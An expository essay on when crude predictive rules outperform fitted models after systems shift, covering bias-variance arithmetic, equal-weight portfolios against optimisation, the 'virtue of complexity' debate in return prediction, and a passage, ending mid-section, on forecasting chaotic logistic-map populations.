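# When a Crude Model Beats a Fitted One: Fragile Models in Changing Systems

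## When a crude model can beat a fitted one

A predictive model is a rule for using known information to predict something unknown, such as next week's flu cases or a patient's chance of surviving an operation. In most predictive models, some numbers are set from past data. To make a fitted model, the builder chooses the form of an equation and adjusts its numbers until the output closely matches that data. A crude model has few or no numbers fitted to data. Splitting savings into equal shares is a crude rule for investing, and "the same as last week" is a crude rule for forecasting almost anything.

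Forecasters in many fields have found crude rules that predict as well as fitted models, or better, once the system has changed, even though the fitted model nearly always looks better on the data used to fit it. The usual explanation is that each component added to a model can be wrong from the start or become outdated, and adds to the work of maintaining the model. A component is any separable part of a model, such as an input, an equation or a correction. A fragile model is one whose accuracy falls sharply when the system it describes changes modestly. Detail makes a model fragile only under certain conditions, which are simple enough to write down.

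### Four sources of error

A bakery's forecast of how many loaves it will sell next Tuesday can miss for four reasons. The first is noise, the variation that comes from whether particular customers happen to want bread, which no forecaster can remove. The second is parameter error, which can occur even when the formula has the right form. It is the gap between the numbers the baker worked out from a short run of sales and the numbers that would make the formula most accurate. The third is structural error, a mismatch between the equations and the way the system works. For example, a formula that adds ten loaves for every degree of cold will fail in a town where people stay indoors below freezing. The fourth is a shift, a change in the system or in how people measure it that comes after the fitting. A rival shop may open, or a new assistant may start counting rolls as loaves.

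These four problems call for different remedies. More data reduces parameter error but not structural error. After the system shifts, adding data from before the shift can make predictions worse, because the old observations outnumber the new ones.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way of splitting up the average squared error of a forecast, which Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review of the field, give as:

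expected squared error = noise + variance + bias²

Variance measures how much the forecast would change if the forecaster refitted the model on each new sample. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the forecasts from all those samples. Parameter error contributes mostly to variance, and structural error mostly to bias.

Suppose the bakery sells an average of 102 loaves on Tuesdays, with random variation whose variance is 100 (a typical deviation of 10 loaves). A crude rule, "always bake 100", has no variance and a bias of 2, so its expected squared error is 100 (random variation) + 4 (squared bias) = 104. The fitted rule, which uses the average of past Tuesdays, has no bias. But with ten Tuesdays of data its variance is 100/10 = 10, so its expected squared error is 110, and the crude rule does better even though its number is wrong. With fifty Tuesdays, the fitted rule's variance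 drops to 2 and its expected squared error to 102, below the crude rule's 104. The two rules tie at twenty-five Tuesdays. More data reduces the variance of a fitted rule, which is why the best level of complexity rises with the amount of data.

A fitted model can also forecast worse than a crude one when its equation is exactly right and the system has not changed, solely because of error in its estimated parameters. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a proof of this by Ca' Zorzi and others for series that drift slowly back towards their average, following an equation in which each value depends on the one before. If a deviation takes more than two years to fade by half, forecasting no change tends to beat estimating that equation from data. So does using the equation with a fixed half-life of five years.

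Suppose the bakery's town changes, and average sales fall by 20 loaves, to 82, and stay there. Forecasters call this a location shift, a change in the average level around which a quantity moves. The fifty-Tuesday average now scores 100 + 2 + 400 = 502, which is worse than the 424 for "always bake 100". But if sales had risen by 20 instead, to 122, the fitted rule would still have scored 502 and the crude one 584. The crude rule did better in the first case because 100 happened to be below the old average, and sales fell. A different crude rule, "the same as last Tuesday", scores a poor 200 when average sales are steady, but returns to 200 one week after either shift. It is adaptive, meaning that it responds quickly to the latest observations. Adaptiveness and crudeness are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A complex model can also be adaptive if its owners refit it every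 week.

### More parts, more ways to diverge

The bakery's fitted rule had one number. Real models may have dozens or hundreds, and the popular argument against them is that each additional component is another one that can fail. Suppose a model has 20 components and each has a 0.95 probability of surviving some change in the world. If the components survive or fail independently, the probability that all of them survive is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, compared with 0.95 for a model with one such component. On average, one of the 20 components fails.

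The historian of science Naomi Oreskes develops this argument in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. Each parameter a modeller adds raises questions about how well it represents the real system, how accurately it has been measured, and how it interacts with the existing parameters. Adding detail therefore never closes the gap between model and system, because it raises new questions as well as settling some. Oreskes calls the result the complexity paradox. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes harder to tell whether a test of it means anything, and people may trust the model more even as its predictions become less certain.

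The count of 0.36, however, treats every failure as equal, when many do no harm. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) measured how many of a model's parameters have a real influence on its output. One example simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste store, through a buffer and the surrounding rock, to people who drink from a contaminated well. The full model has ten uncertain parameters, of which six pass the usual threshold for influence. Errors in the other four would barely change the output. As the modellers extended the chain from the waste to the buffer, the rock and the drinking water, the number of influential parameters rose from one to two, five and six, and the spread of the output widened at every stage. In more than two million artificial models, the spread also tended to grow with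 added parameters and with interactions among them, but some models of quite different complexity had the same spread.

A model's estimates can also have a narrow spread and still be wrong. Puy and colleagues show this themselves with a formula for irrigation water that uses the rate at which a reference crop loses moisture. About fifty equations exist for that rate, and two of the most popular can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more. The spread was much wider when the researchers varied the equation than when they used only one. Using one equation narrows the spread by leaving out this structural error, which doesn't bring the model any closer to the truth.

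Failures can also offset each other. If twenty components are each off by one unit, in independent directions, the typical total error is about 4.5 units (the square root of 20) rather than 20. Oreskes reports a 1973 analysis by O'Neill of how radioactive substances move through ecosystems. In that analysis, systematic bias shrank as the model gained variables, but uncertainty grew because each variable added its own measurement error.

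The calculation also assumes that the components survive or fail independently. If all twenty rely on one sensor, the chance that all survive goes back up to 0.95, and in the remaining cases they all fail together. The count also doesn't account for what the crude model does in place of the missing components. Leaving out the effect of temperature on bread sales amounts to setting that effect at zero, which can be wrong before a change and more wrong after it. Each component matters according to whether the model does better with it or without it, and counting components can't settle that.

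### The half-overlap condition

*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out that comparison exactly for one simple case. It compares a linear model, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights, to a flexible model that has the same linear part plus a nonlinear rule, such as a curve or a threshold. Both models are learned in an old setting and used in a new one, such as another hospital or another decade.

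They make four assumptions. First, the inputs have the same distribution in both settings. Second, the same family of linear rules is available in both. Third, the best possible prediction in each setting is a shared linear part plus a nonlinear remainder that no linear rule can capture even in part. Fourth, the outcome equals this best prediction plus noise that averages zero whatever the inputs are. At first, they also assume that both models have learned their parts perfectly, so there is no parameter error.

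Write g for the nonlinear remainder in the old setting and h for the one in the new. In the new setting the linear model misses h altogether, so its squared error, beyond noise, is the average of h². The flexible model predicts g where the truth is h, so its squared error is the average of (h − g)². Expand the square, subtract, and the h² terms cancel:

flexible error − linear error = average of g² − 2 × average of g·h

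Now define the overlap A as the average of g·h divided by the average of g². It measures how strongly the old rule still operates, in the same direction, in the new setting. The difference becomes

flexible error − linear error = (average of g²) × (1 − 2A)

and the flexible model is worse whenever A is below 1/2. The reason for the half is easiest to see when the new rule is just a weakened copy of the old one. At half strength, leaving the rule out misses by half its size and keeping it in overshoots by half its size, so the two models tie. Any weaker than that, and the overshoot costs more than the omission.

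Suppose the rule has an average squared size of 4. The flexible model's squared error is then 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 higher than the linear model's at A = 0.25, and 2 lower at A = 0.75.

Real models also have parameter error, and a flexible one usually has more of it. Lin and colleagues add a term for the difference in average squared estimation error, V_F for the flexible model minus V_L for the linear one. For this step they need a further assumption, which they call strong: that the estimation errors do not line up, on average, with whatever each model misses in the new setting. The linear model then wins whenever

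A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2 × average of g²)

If the flexible model's estimation error is larger by 3, the threshold rises to 0.5 + 3/8 = 0.875. At A = 0.75, the flexible model then trails by 1 instead of leading by 2.

| Overlap A | Flexible minus linear, no estimation error | Flexible minus linear, estimation error 3 larger |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (rule reverses) | +12 | +15 |
| 0 (rule vanishes) | +4 | +7 |
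| 0.25 | +2 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +3 |
| 0.75 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 (rule survives intact) | −4 | −1 |

The flexible model gains 4 over the linear one if the rule survives intact and loses 12 if the rule reverses. In the old setting, it beats the linear model by the full 4 before estimation error, whatever A turns out to be. A modeller who tests on a random tenth of the old data, held back from fitting, will therefore see this advantage but learn nothing about A.

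Lin and colleagues point to unrecorded factors as a reason A would fall. Suppose the baker has noticed that more than forty customers before nine o'clock means a very busy day. The rule works because the early customers are commuters who return for a loaf in the evening, but the baker records only the head count. If the railway then reroutes its trains and students replace the commuters, the count may stay the same but no longer predict a very busy day. Missing information lowers A only if the link between what the baker records and what the baker doesn't also changes.

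The paper makes clear that the result applies only narrowly. A linear relationship can break as easily as a curved one, and then the linear model also becomes less accurate. If the mix of inputs changes, the best straight-line approximation to a curve may change too, even if the curve itself doesn't. The figure of 1/2 applies to squared error and would not carry over to, for example, rare disasters or the accuracy of predicted probabilities. And if a nonlinear pattern is stable, a model that leaves it out underfits.

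The algebra is more general than the paper's title, though, because the subtraction never uses the fact that g is curved. Let g be the contribution of any component, and let h be everything the model without that component gets wrong in the new setting. The same formula then gives the gain or loss from keeping the component.

### The case for complexity

The best recent statement of the opposing view is *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few meaningful components, or because it is inflexible and could match only a narrow range of data. The two often go together, but not always, so the number of components is a poor guide to how easily a model can fit noise. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, has many theoretical components, yet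 it makes extremely precise predictions that leave little room for adjustment. By contrast, a nonlinear formula with a single adjustable number can trace almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant.

Second, they argue that a simplification is itself a claim about the world and may be false. Assuming "no effect" is sensible for an untested drug, but aspirin has known effects throughout the body, so assuming it has no side effects is likely to predict worse than a more complicated assumption. Overly simple models can even produce patterns that are not there. For example, some analyses of brain recordings report oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time. In the terms used above, these are structural errors in the crude model that appear even without a shift.

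The most surprising evidence is that models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than data points can predict well. By the classical account, such a model should predict badly because it can pass through every noisy observation exactly. Dubova and colleagues give an example using polynomials, curves whose degree limits how many bends they can have. The data come from a curve of degree 3 with noise added. A straight line (degree 1) fits badly because it is too stiff. Degree 3 does well, and degree 20 predicts badly because it swings wildly between the points. But degree 1,000 does well again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because prediction error falls, rises, and then falls again as parameters are added. The likely reason is that when a huge number of curves fit the data, the fitting procedure tends to settle on a smooth one, providing the restraint that a modeller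 would otherwise impose by hand.

Large models have also had practical successes, such as predicting protein structures. In forecasting, the record is mixed. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the first two M competitions, in which forecasters tried rival methods on the same data, as support for simple methods. In the fourth, more complex methods tended to do better, and the top entries combined several methods. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025), climate forecasts also improve when researchers pool dozens of models from different laboratories, even models that contradict one another.

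That last case doesn't fit easily with the "more ways to diverge" argument, since a pool of dozens of models has an enormous number of parts. The difference is in how the parts are arranged. In a chain like the waste-store model, an error in an early link passes through every later one, whereas in an equal average of twenty models, a 10-unit error in one model moves the result by half a unit.

Double descent bears on the estimation term in the half-overlap condition. It shows that V_F can be small even for a gigantic model, so a large number of parameters doesn't necessarily push the threshold far above 1/2. It has no direct bearing on A. The polynomial of degree 1,000 did well on fresh data from the same curve, and Dubova and colleagues list as an open question how well such models carry over to entirely new settings. Their argument about false simplifications does bear strongly on A, because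 a real and stable aspirin effect has an overlap near 1, and a model that omits it misses the whole gain. Flexible models also have an advantage that the two-setting comparison leaves out. If the training data cover many hospitals or many decades, fitting may be able to identify the rules that survive a change of setting and drop the rest.

They also grant that people in finance and engineering sometimes overlook simpler models that would be more robust. One of them, Gerd Gigerenzer, has argued elsewhere that forecasters worry too much about bias and too little about variance.

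### Unknown unknowns

A different objection comes from a debate about how to act when the consequences reach into the far future. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) consider people who know that even their everyday choices may have vast long-run effects but have no idea what those effects are. They look for a solution in the procedures such people use to decide, including simple rules of thumb. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked what the argument for such rules is in an online forum post, *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* DiGiovanni reads part of Thorstad and Mogensen's defence as resting on the trade-off between bias and variance. He replies that this trade-off is irrelevant because unknown unknowns are a problem of misspecification, meaning that the model leaves out things that matter and nobody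 knows which.

This criticism is right about the bias–variance argument taken alone. The bakery's crude rule beat the ten-Tuesday average because ten Tuesdays are few, and we can't tell from that what happens when the rival shop opens. The arithmetic above also shows that variance hardly matters when the stakes of getting the structure wrong are large enough. With a rule of squared size 4, an extra estimation error of 3 raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.875. With a rule of squared size 400, the same error raises it to just under 0.504.

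Despite this objection, simple rules can still have an advantage under misspecification. The first version of the result by Lin and colleagues has no estimation error. The only problem is a mismatch between the old rule and the new setting, and the simpler model still does better if A is below 1/2. The term h can stand for everything the simpler model leaves out, including causes that nobody has thought of.

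Someone facing unknown unknowns does not know A, but they need only its average value to compare the models. This is because the difference in error is proportional to 1 − 2A for a rule of a given size. If the extra rule is equally likely to survive intact or vanish, the average is 1/2 and the models tie, so even a little additional estimation error in the detailed model makes the crude one better. If the rule is equally likely to survive intact, vanish or reverse, the average is 0 and the crude model is clearly better. If most rules of that kind survive most changes, the detailed model is better. Someone with no grounds for any of these averages cannot tell which model to prefer, so DiGiovanni's doubt still applies.

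A crude model can also beat a flexible one without being robust. Suppose the new setting contains an unforeseen influence with a squared size of 1,000, unrelated to anything in either model. The crude model's error beyond noise is then 1,000 and the flexible model's is 1,004, so the crude model is more accurate but still useless. The half-overlap condition establishes which model has the smaller error, but not whether that error is small enough for the model to be useful.

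The obvious evidence for an average value of A is the record of how detailed and crude models performed when systems changed. DiGiovanni also argues that a good record on ordinary problems does not show that the same rules would work on the scale of the whole future, where different causes may dominate. That seems a fair reply for the far future, but it is much weaker for a portfolio or a flu forecast, where the next change will probably resemble some that forecasters have already seen.

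## Dividing money equally versus optimising a portfolio

An investor choosing among N assets can put 1/N of the money in each and trade back to equal amounts every month. The fitted alternative is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It divides the money to get the best trade-off between expected return and risk, measured as the variance of the portfolio's return.

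The optimiser needs an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance for every pair. Covariance measures how much two assets' returns move together, which matters because assets that fall at different times make a portfolio safer. For 25 assets, the optimiser needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 estimates in total. For 50 assets, it needs 1,325 estimates, of which 1,225 are covariances. Ten years of monthly returns provide about 8.6 observations per estimate with 25 assets, but only 4.5 with 50.

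### How a small error becomes a large bet

The optimiser magnifies errors in its inputs. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an early version of their 2009 paper, illustrates this with two assets that have the same true expected return, 8% a year (taken here as the return above that of a safe asset), and the same true volatility, or standard deviation of annual returns, 20%. Their correlation is 0.99. The best division puts half the money in each.

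Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%. For two equally volatile assets with expected returns m₁ and m₂ and correlation ρ, the optimal weights are in the proportion

(m₁ − ρm₂) : (m₂ − ρm₁)

which here is (9 − 7.92) : (8 − 8.91), or 1.08 : −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second. A negative weight is a short sale, in which the investor borrows an asset, sells it and spends the proceeds on something else. On the estimated numbers the trade looks sensible. The two assets almost always move together, so holding one against the other seems to earn an extra point at very little risk.

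An error of one point is ordinary, since with ten years of independent returns, the typical error in the estimated gap between these two assets would be about 0.9 points. The optimised portfolio still has a true expected return of 8%, because both assets earn 8%, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%. A shift in the correlation does far more damage. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.90, the optimised portfolio's volatility jumps to 56%, while the equal-shares portfolio's stays close to 20%.

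### Fourteen models against equal shares

DeMiguel and colleagues compared equal shares with 14 portfolio models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The datasets included US sectors and industries, national stock indexes, and groups of companies sorted by size and by the ratio of accounting value to market value. They fitted each model to the previous 120 months, recorded its portfolio's return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

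Some of the 14 models were attempts to repair the plain optimiser. Bayesian versions pulled the estimated returns towards a common value or towards the values implied by an asset-pricing theory. Others prohibited short sales, minimised variance while ignoring expected returns, or mixed several portfolios.

The researchers used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. The certainty-equivalent return is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover is the share of the portfolio traded each month, which matters because trading costs money.

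None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures. On the US sectors, an optimiser given the whole history in advance would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the 0.19 of equal shares. The same optimiser using only past data had a ratio of 0.08. On the industry data, its weights ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to +970,000 per cent. The Bayesian repairs helped only slightly. One of them, the Bayes-Stein portfolio, had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares on just one dataset, which contained three assets and so required only nine estimates. Even there, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

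The paper recommends equal shares only as a benchmark that a better method ought to beat, not as an investment strategy. Equal shares are optimal only if each asset's expected return is proportional to its covariance with the equal-shares portfolio, which nobody thinks is exactly true. The crude rule therefore has a structural error, and DeMiguel and colleagues worked out how much data an optimiser needs before its parameter error does less harm than this structural error.

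### Where the 3,000 months come from

Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of equal shares. The cost of using equal shares is proportional to S² − E². The optimiser avoids this cost but has to estimate N expected returns from M months of data, and in the same units each estimate adds 1/M to its expected loss. If the covariances are known, the optimiser does better on average when N/M is less than S² − E², or

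M > N / (S² − E²)

This is the same balance between variance and squared bias as in the bakery.

For the US stock market, the paper sets S at 0.15 and E at 0.12, so S² − E² is 0.0081. With 25 assets, the optimiser needs 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months of data. With 50, it needs about 6,170. The paper's full formula also allows for errors in the covariances, which raises the requirement further. The paper therefore gives the requirements as more than 3,000 and more than 6,000 months, while analysts typically use 60 or 120.

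These figures depend heavily on how much better the best portfolio is than equal shares. If the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal shares have 0.20, a little over 200 months of data is enough for 25 assets, and about 600 for 50.

Three thousand months is 250 years, which counting back from 2006 reaches 1756, several decades before the New York Stock Exchange was founded. Companies, industries, currencies and laws have changed so much since then that most of those observations would describe markets that no longer exist. The formula, however, assumes that the true averages and covariances never change. The researchers also simulated markets that met this assumption. With 25 or 50 assets and a realistic amount of company-specific risk, the plain optimiser had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal shares even with 6,000 months of data. Parameter error is therefore enough to explain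 the optimiser's failure, and waiting for more data would not fix it in real markets, because they change in the meantime.

### Expected returns do most of the harm

The formula contains N/M even when the covariances are known exactly, and DeMiguel and colleagues conclude that errors in expected returns do much more damage than errors in covariances. Chopra and Ziemba had already measured this difference in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice* (1993). They took ten large US stocks, treated the historical estimates as the truth, and added random errors to one kind of input at a time. For an investor with a moderate tolerance for risk, errors in expected returns did roughly ten times as much damage as errors of the same relative size in variances, and twenty times as much as errors in covariances. The gap was wider for investors willing to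 take more risk.

Expected returns are also harder to estimate than variances and covariances. An asset's average growth rate over ten years depends only on its starting and ending prices (counting reinvested dividends), so checking the price daily instead of monthly doesn't improve the estimate. More frequent prices do improve estimates of variances and covariances, because those depend on the movements in between.

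An investor can therefore use a minimum-variance portfolio, which keeps the covariances and ignores the expected returns. In the two-asset example, this goes back to half in each asset. A ban on short sales also limits the damage, changing the weights from 635% and −535% to 100% and 0%. In the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, the minimum-variance portfolio with a ban on short sales was among the strongest competitors, and performed about as well as equal shares. It had a higher Sharpe ratio on four of the six datasets they report in detail, though mostly by margins too small to rule out chance, and it usually required more trading.

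Kritzman, Page and Turkington also objected to the test itself in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), arguing that short rolling windows produce expected returns too implausible for any sensible investor to use. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when the expected returns came from longer histories, or even from simple, merely plausible assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the plain optimiser, since few professionals would accept a weight of several million per cent. But supplying plausible returns by hand replaces the fitted numbers that caused the trouble.

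The choice of datasets also matters, and the original data ended in 2004. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Their Sharpe ratios are net of trading costs. The table compares the plain optimiser with equal shares in both studies.

| Assets | Study | Optimiser with hindsight | Optimiser using past 120 months | Equal shares |
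|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| US sectors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| National indexes | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| National indexes | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Size and value groups plus four factors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Size and value groups plus four factors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

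The optimiser clearly wins in the bottom row. The assets there include "factors", ready-made strategies such as buying recent winners and selling recent losers, so choosing well could gain a lot. Choosing well could also have gained a lot in the original data, but the optimiser captured none of that gain.

More strategies beat equal shares in the replication than in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets, but none did so on every dataset. The strategy that won most often gives each asset an equal share of the risk instead of the money, and its margins were small (0.231 against 0.221 on the industry data, for example). No strategy won systematically when the researchers estimated from all the data available at each date, or when they held portfolios for a year instead of a month. An investor could have beaten equal shares on several of these datasets,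 but would have needed to know in advance which model to use on each.

### Equal weights in other kinds of prediction

Psychologists had found something similar decades earlier when predicting how people would perform. A standard method is linear regression, which uses past cases to fit a weight for each measurement. Einhorn and Hogarth, in *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making* (1975), found that putting all the measurements on a common scale and giving each a weight of one usually produces a score close to the regression's. The two scores agree more closely when the measurements are correlated with each other, and less closely when there are many of them.

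Suppose the best prediction is 2x + y, where x and y are test scores on the same scale with a correlation of 0.5. The equal-weight score x + y has a correlation of 0.98 with the best prediction, even though it gets the relative importance of the tests wrong by a factor of two. If the tests are uncorrelated, the correlation is still 0.95. Finding the exact weights therefore gains little, and a small sample can easily give weights that are further off than equal ones. Getting the sign of a weight wrong is much more serious. If the best prediction is 2x − y and the tests again have a correlation of 0.5, its correlation with x + y falls to 0.5.

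Robyn Dawes called such formulas "improper linear models" in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), because their weights are not chosen to best fit the data. One example used ten measurements to predict the grades of 90 graduate students. The equal-weight score had a correlation of 0.60 with actual grades, against 0.57 for regression weights tested on students outside the fitting sample. Another example used personality-test scores to separate neurotic from psychotic patients, with data from 861 patients. Regression weights had the higher correlation in that case, 0.46 against 0.34.

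Even with equal weights, someone has to choose the measurements and know whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the prediction. Admissions tutors know that higher test scores go with better grades. An investor looking at interest rates, inflation and dividends knows much less about which of them predict next month's stock returns, or in which direction.

### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months of data

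Since errors in expected returns do most of the harm, better return forecasts would be valuable. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) propose the opposite extreme from equal weights. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, they argue that simple models severely understate how predictable the stock market is, and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

The most striking model in "The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" starts with 15 predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. It takes randomly weighted sums of them and applies sine and cosine to each sum, producing 12,000 new predictors called random Fourier features. A regression then fits 12,000 coefficients to 12 months of returns. Its forecast determines how much to invest in the US stock market, and over the historical record the strategy earned more than its exposure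 to the market would explain.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that this model in effect follows a much simpler rule. When a regression has more predictors than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns it was fitted to, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar month in a 12-month window is nearly always the latest. The forecast therefore becomes a bet that recent returns will continue, which investors call momentum. The bet is smaller when the predictors are volatile, because past months then resemble the present less.

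Nagel wrote this rule down directly, with weights that fall linearly over 12 months and a divisor for the predictors' variance. The rule's ratio of extra return to the risk of that extra return was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model.

Nagel tested whether the model had learned from the data that momentum is profitable by altering the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The strategy still followed momentum and lost money. Nagel also scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while keeping their slow movement, and the strategy earned nearly as much as before. These two tests are the strongest evidence in the dispute, because a model that had found a real signal should have behaved differently in both.

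Other critics reach a similar conclusion by adding a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. Elmore and Strauss (2025) report that with a large penalty, the model's forecasts have a 97.5% correlation with the average return of the past 12 months. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, added the constant term that the original model lacked and used past data to set the penalty each month. In 48% of months, this procedure selected the heaviest penalty available. The 12,000-feature model was typically about as flexible as an ordinary model with 2.5 parameters, as measured by how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. Its forecasts were slightly worse than the 12-month average.

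That average is a crude, adaptive rule, and it also failed after a shift. Guo and colleagues found that between 1931 and 1974, investing in proportion to it gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020, it gave 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market. The complex model's performance deteriorated in the same way because it took much the same positions.

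Malamud and Kelly, two of the original authors, reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish "nominal" complexity, the number of parameters, from "effective" complexity, and say the debate helps to explain how complex models learn from small samples. This distinction answers the objection that 12,000 parameters must overfit 12 observations, but it doesn't explain why the model still traded on momentum after Nagel had reversed the pattern.

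### When the link between predictors and returns changes

Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, derive what happens to such models when the relationship between predictors and returns changes after fitting. Their simplest case has independent predictors on a common scale, no penalty, and c parameters per observation, where c is greater than 1. Subtracting the error of a forecast of zero from the error in their formula gives

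model error − zero-forecast error = noise/(c − 1) + (b²/c) × (1 − 2A)

Here b² is the squared size of the old coefficients and A is their overlap with the new ones, so this is the half-overlap condition with an added term for noise.

When c is 1,000, as with 12,000 features and 12 months, both terms are close to zero. The model has learned so little that a shift can hardly hurt it, but it can also hardly beat a forecast of zero. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that predictors rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns, so the noise is usually at least 19 times the size of the signal. With that much noise, the model in this simple case loses to the zero forecast even if the old relationship still holds.

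Laguerre shows that a random-feature model can beat the zero forecast when the predictors differ in how much they matter and the penalty is heavy enough. The model needs a stronger signal if there is a shift, and extra features increase the damage if the signal weakens after fitting. An investor can calculate the smallest penalty that protects against a given weakening. Portfolios built this way did substantially better than ones that bet on recent price moves reversing.

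Performance still varies greatly with the period. Coqueret and Laguerre tested the original strategy over separate 15-year periods and found an average monthly return of about 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. Nagel, by contrast, found that nearly all the gains came before 1980. The two studies measure different things, since Nagel counts only the return that market exposure wouldn't explain.

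Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, choose the model and the length of its data window together, because a complex model needs a long window, which is more likely to include data from before the latest shift. They compare how well the candidates predicted recent returns. On 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, their method explained 4.9% of the variation in returns, 14% more than the best method with a fixed window. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33.

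The benefit was clearest in the 1990 recession, when the procedure explained 2.7% of the variation and the medium- and long-window methods did worse than a forecast of zero. In 2008 it explained 4.1%, barely more than the 3.9% explained by the best long-window method. Choosing the window well seems to help most when a downturn is short, because a method with a fixed window has no time to adjust.

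The case for complexity is stronger when the task is to choose among many stocks instead of timing the whole market, because each month then supplies a return for every stock. Nagel accepts that a shorter history may be enough here. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, built portfolios from up to 432 million candidate factors, using 180 months of data at a time. A dense portfolio used all the candidates, and a sparse one selected at most 180 of them. The dense portfolio outperformed the sparse one when there were fewer candidates, but with all 432 million the sparse one did slightly better, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. Both figures are around seven times the 0.5 that DeMiguel and colleagues used for the US market as a whole. The sparse portfolio improved as candidates were added, so cutting the list in advance would have made it worse.

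## Forecasting animal populations with the right equations

Nobody knows the equations that generate stock returns, so a portfolio model that fails may have the wrong equations as well as the wrong parameter values. Ecologists can separate the two problems by simulating an animal population, giving a forecaster the exact equations behind it, and withholding only the parameter values. The fitted model then has no structural error, and the system doesn't shift, because the same equations run from start to finish. If the fitted model forecasts worse than the same equations with their true parameter values, the reason must be parameter error.

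A mechanistic model uses equations that describe how a system works, such as how crowding slows breeding. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) found that a method without such equations gave better short-term forecasts than the correct mechanistic model.

### The logistic map

The simplest of their four simulated systems was the logistic map:

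x' = rx(1 − x)

Here x is this year's population, as a fraction of the level at which crowding would leave no survivors, and x' is next year's. The parameter r is the factor by which a very small population multiplies in a year. As x grows, the term (1 − x) shrinks, which lowers the growth rate.

If r is below 1, the population dies out. Between 1 and 3 it settles at 1 − 1/r, which is 0.6 when r is 2.5. Above 3 it overshoots, and good years alternate with bad ones. By about 3.5 the cycle has begun to double in length, and at about 3.57 the motion becomes chaotic. The population then never settles into a repeating cycle, and small differences between two starting points grow until the two paths have nothing to do with each other. (Regular cycles return in some narrow ranges of r above 3.57.)

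Perretti and colleagues used r = 3.7. The table shows two populations with that value and no randomness, one starting at 0.30 and the other at 0.31.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Start at 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

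The gap is 0.08 after four years and 0.34 after eight. With r = 2.5, both populations would have settled at 0.6.

### The experiment

In the logistic test, random disturbances changed the true population by about 0.5% a year, and counting errors made each recorded figure wrong by about 20%. The forecaster used 50 years of counts for fitting and the next 50 years for testing.

To fit the equations, Perretti and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that samples possible parameter values, most often those that best account for the data. The estimates were often far from the true values, so the fitted models forecast badly. They also led to wrong conclusions about how the populations behaved.

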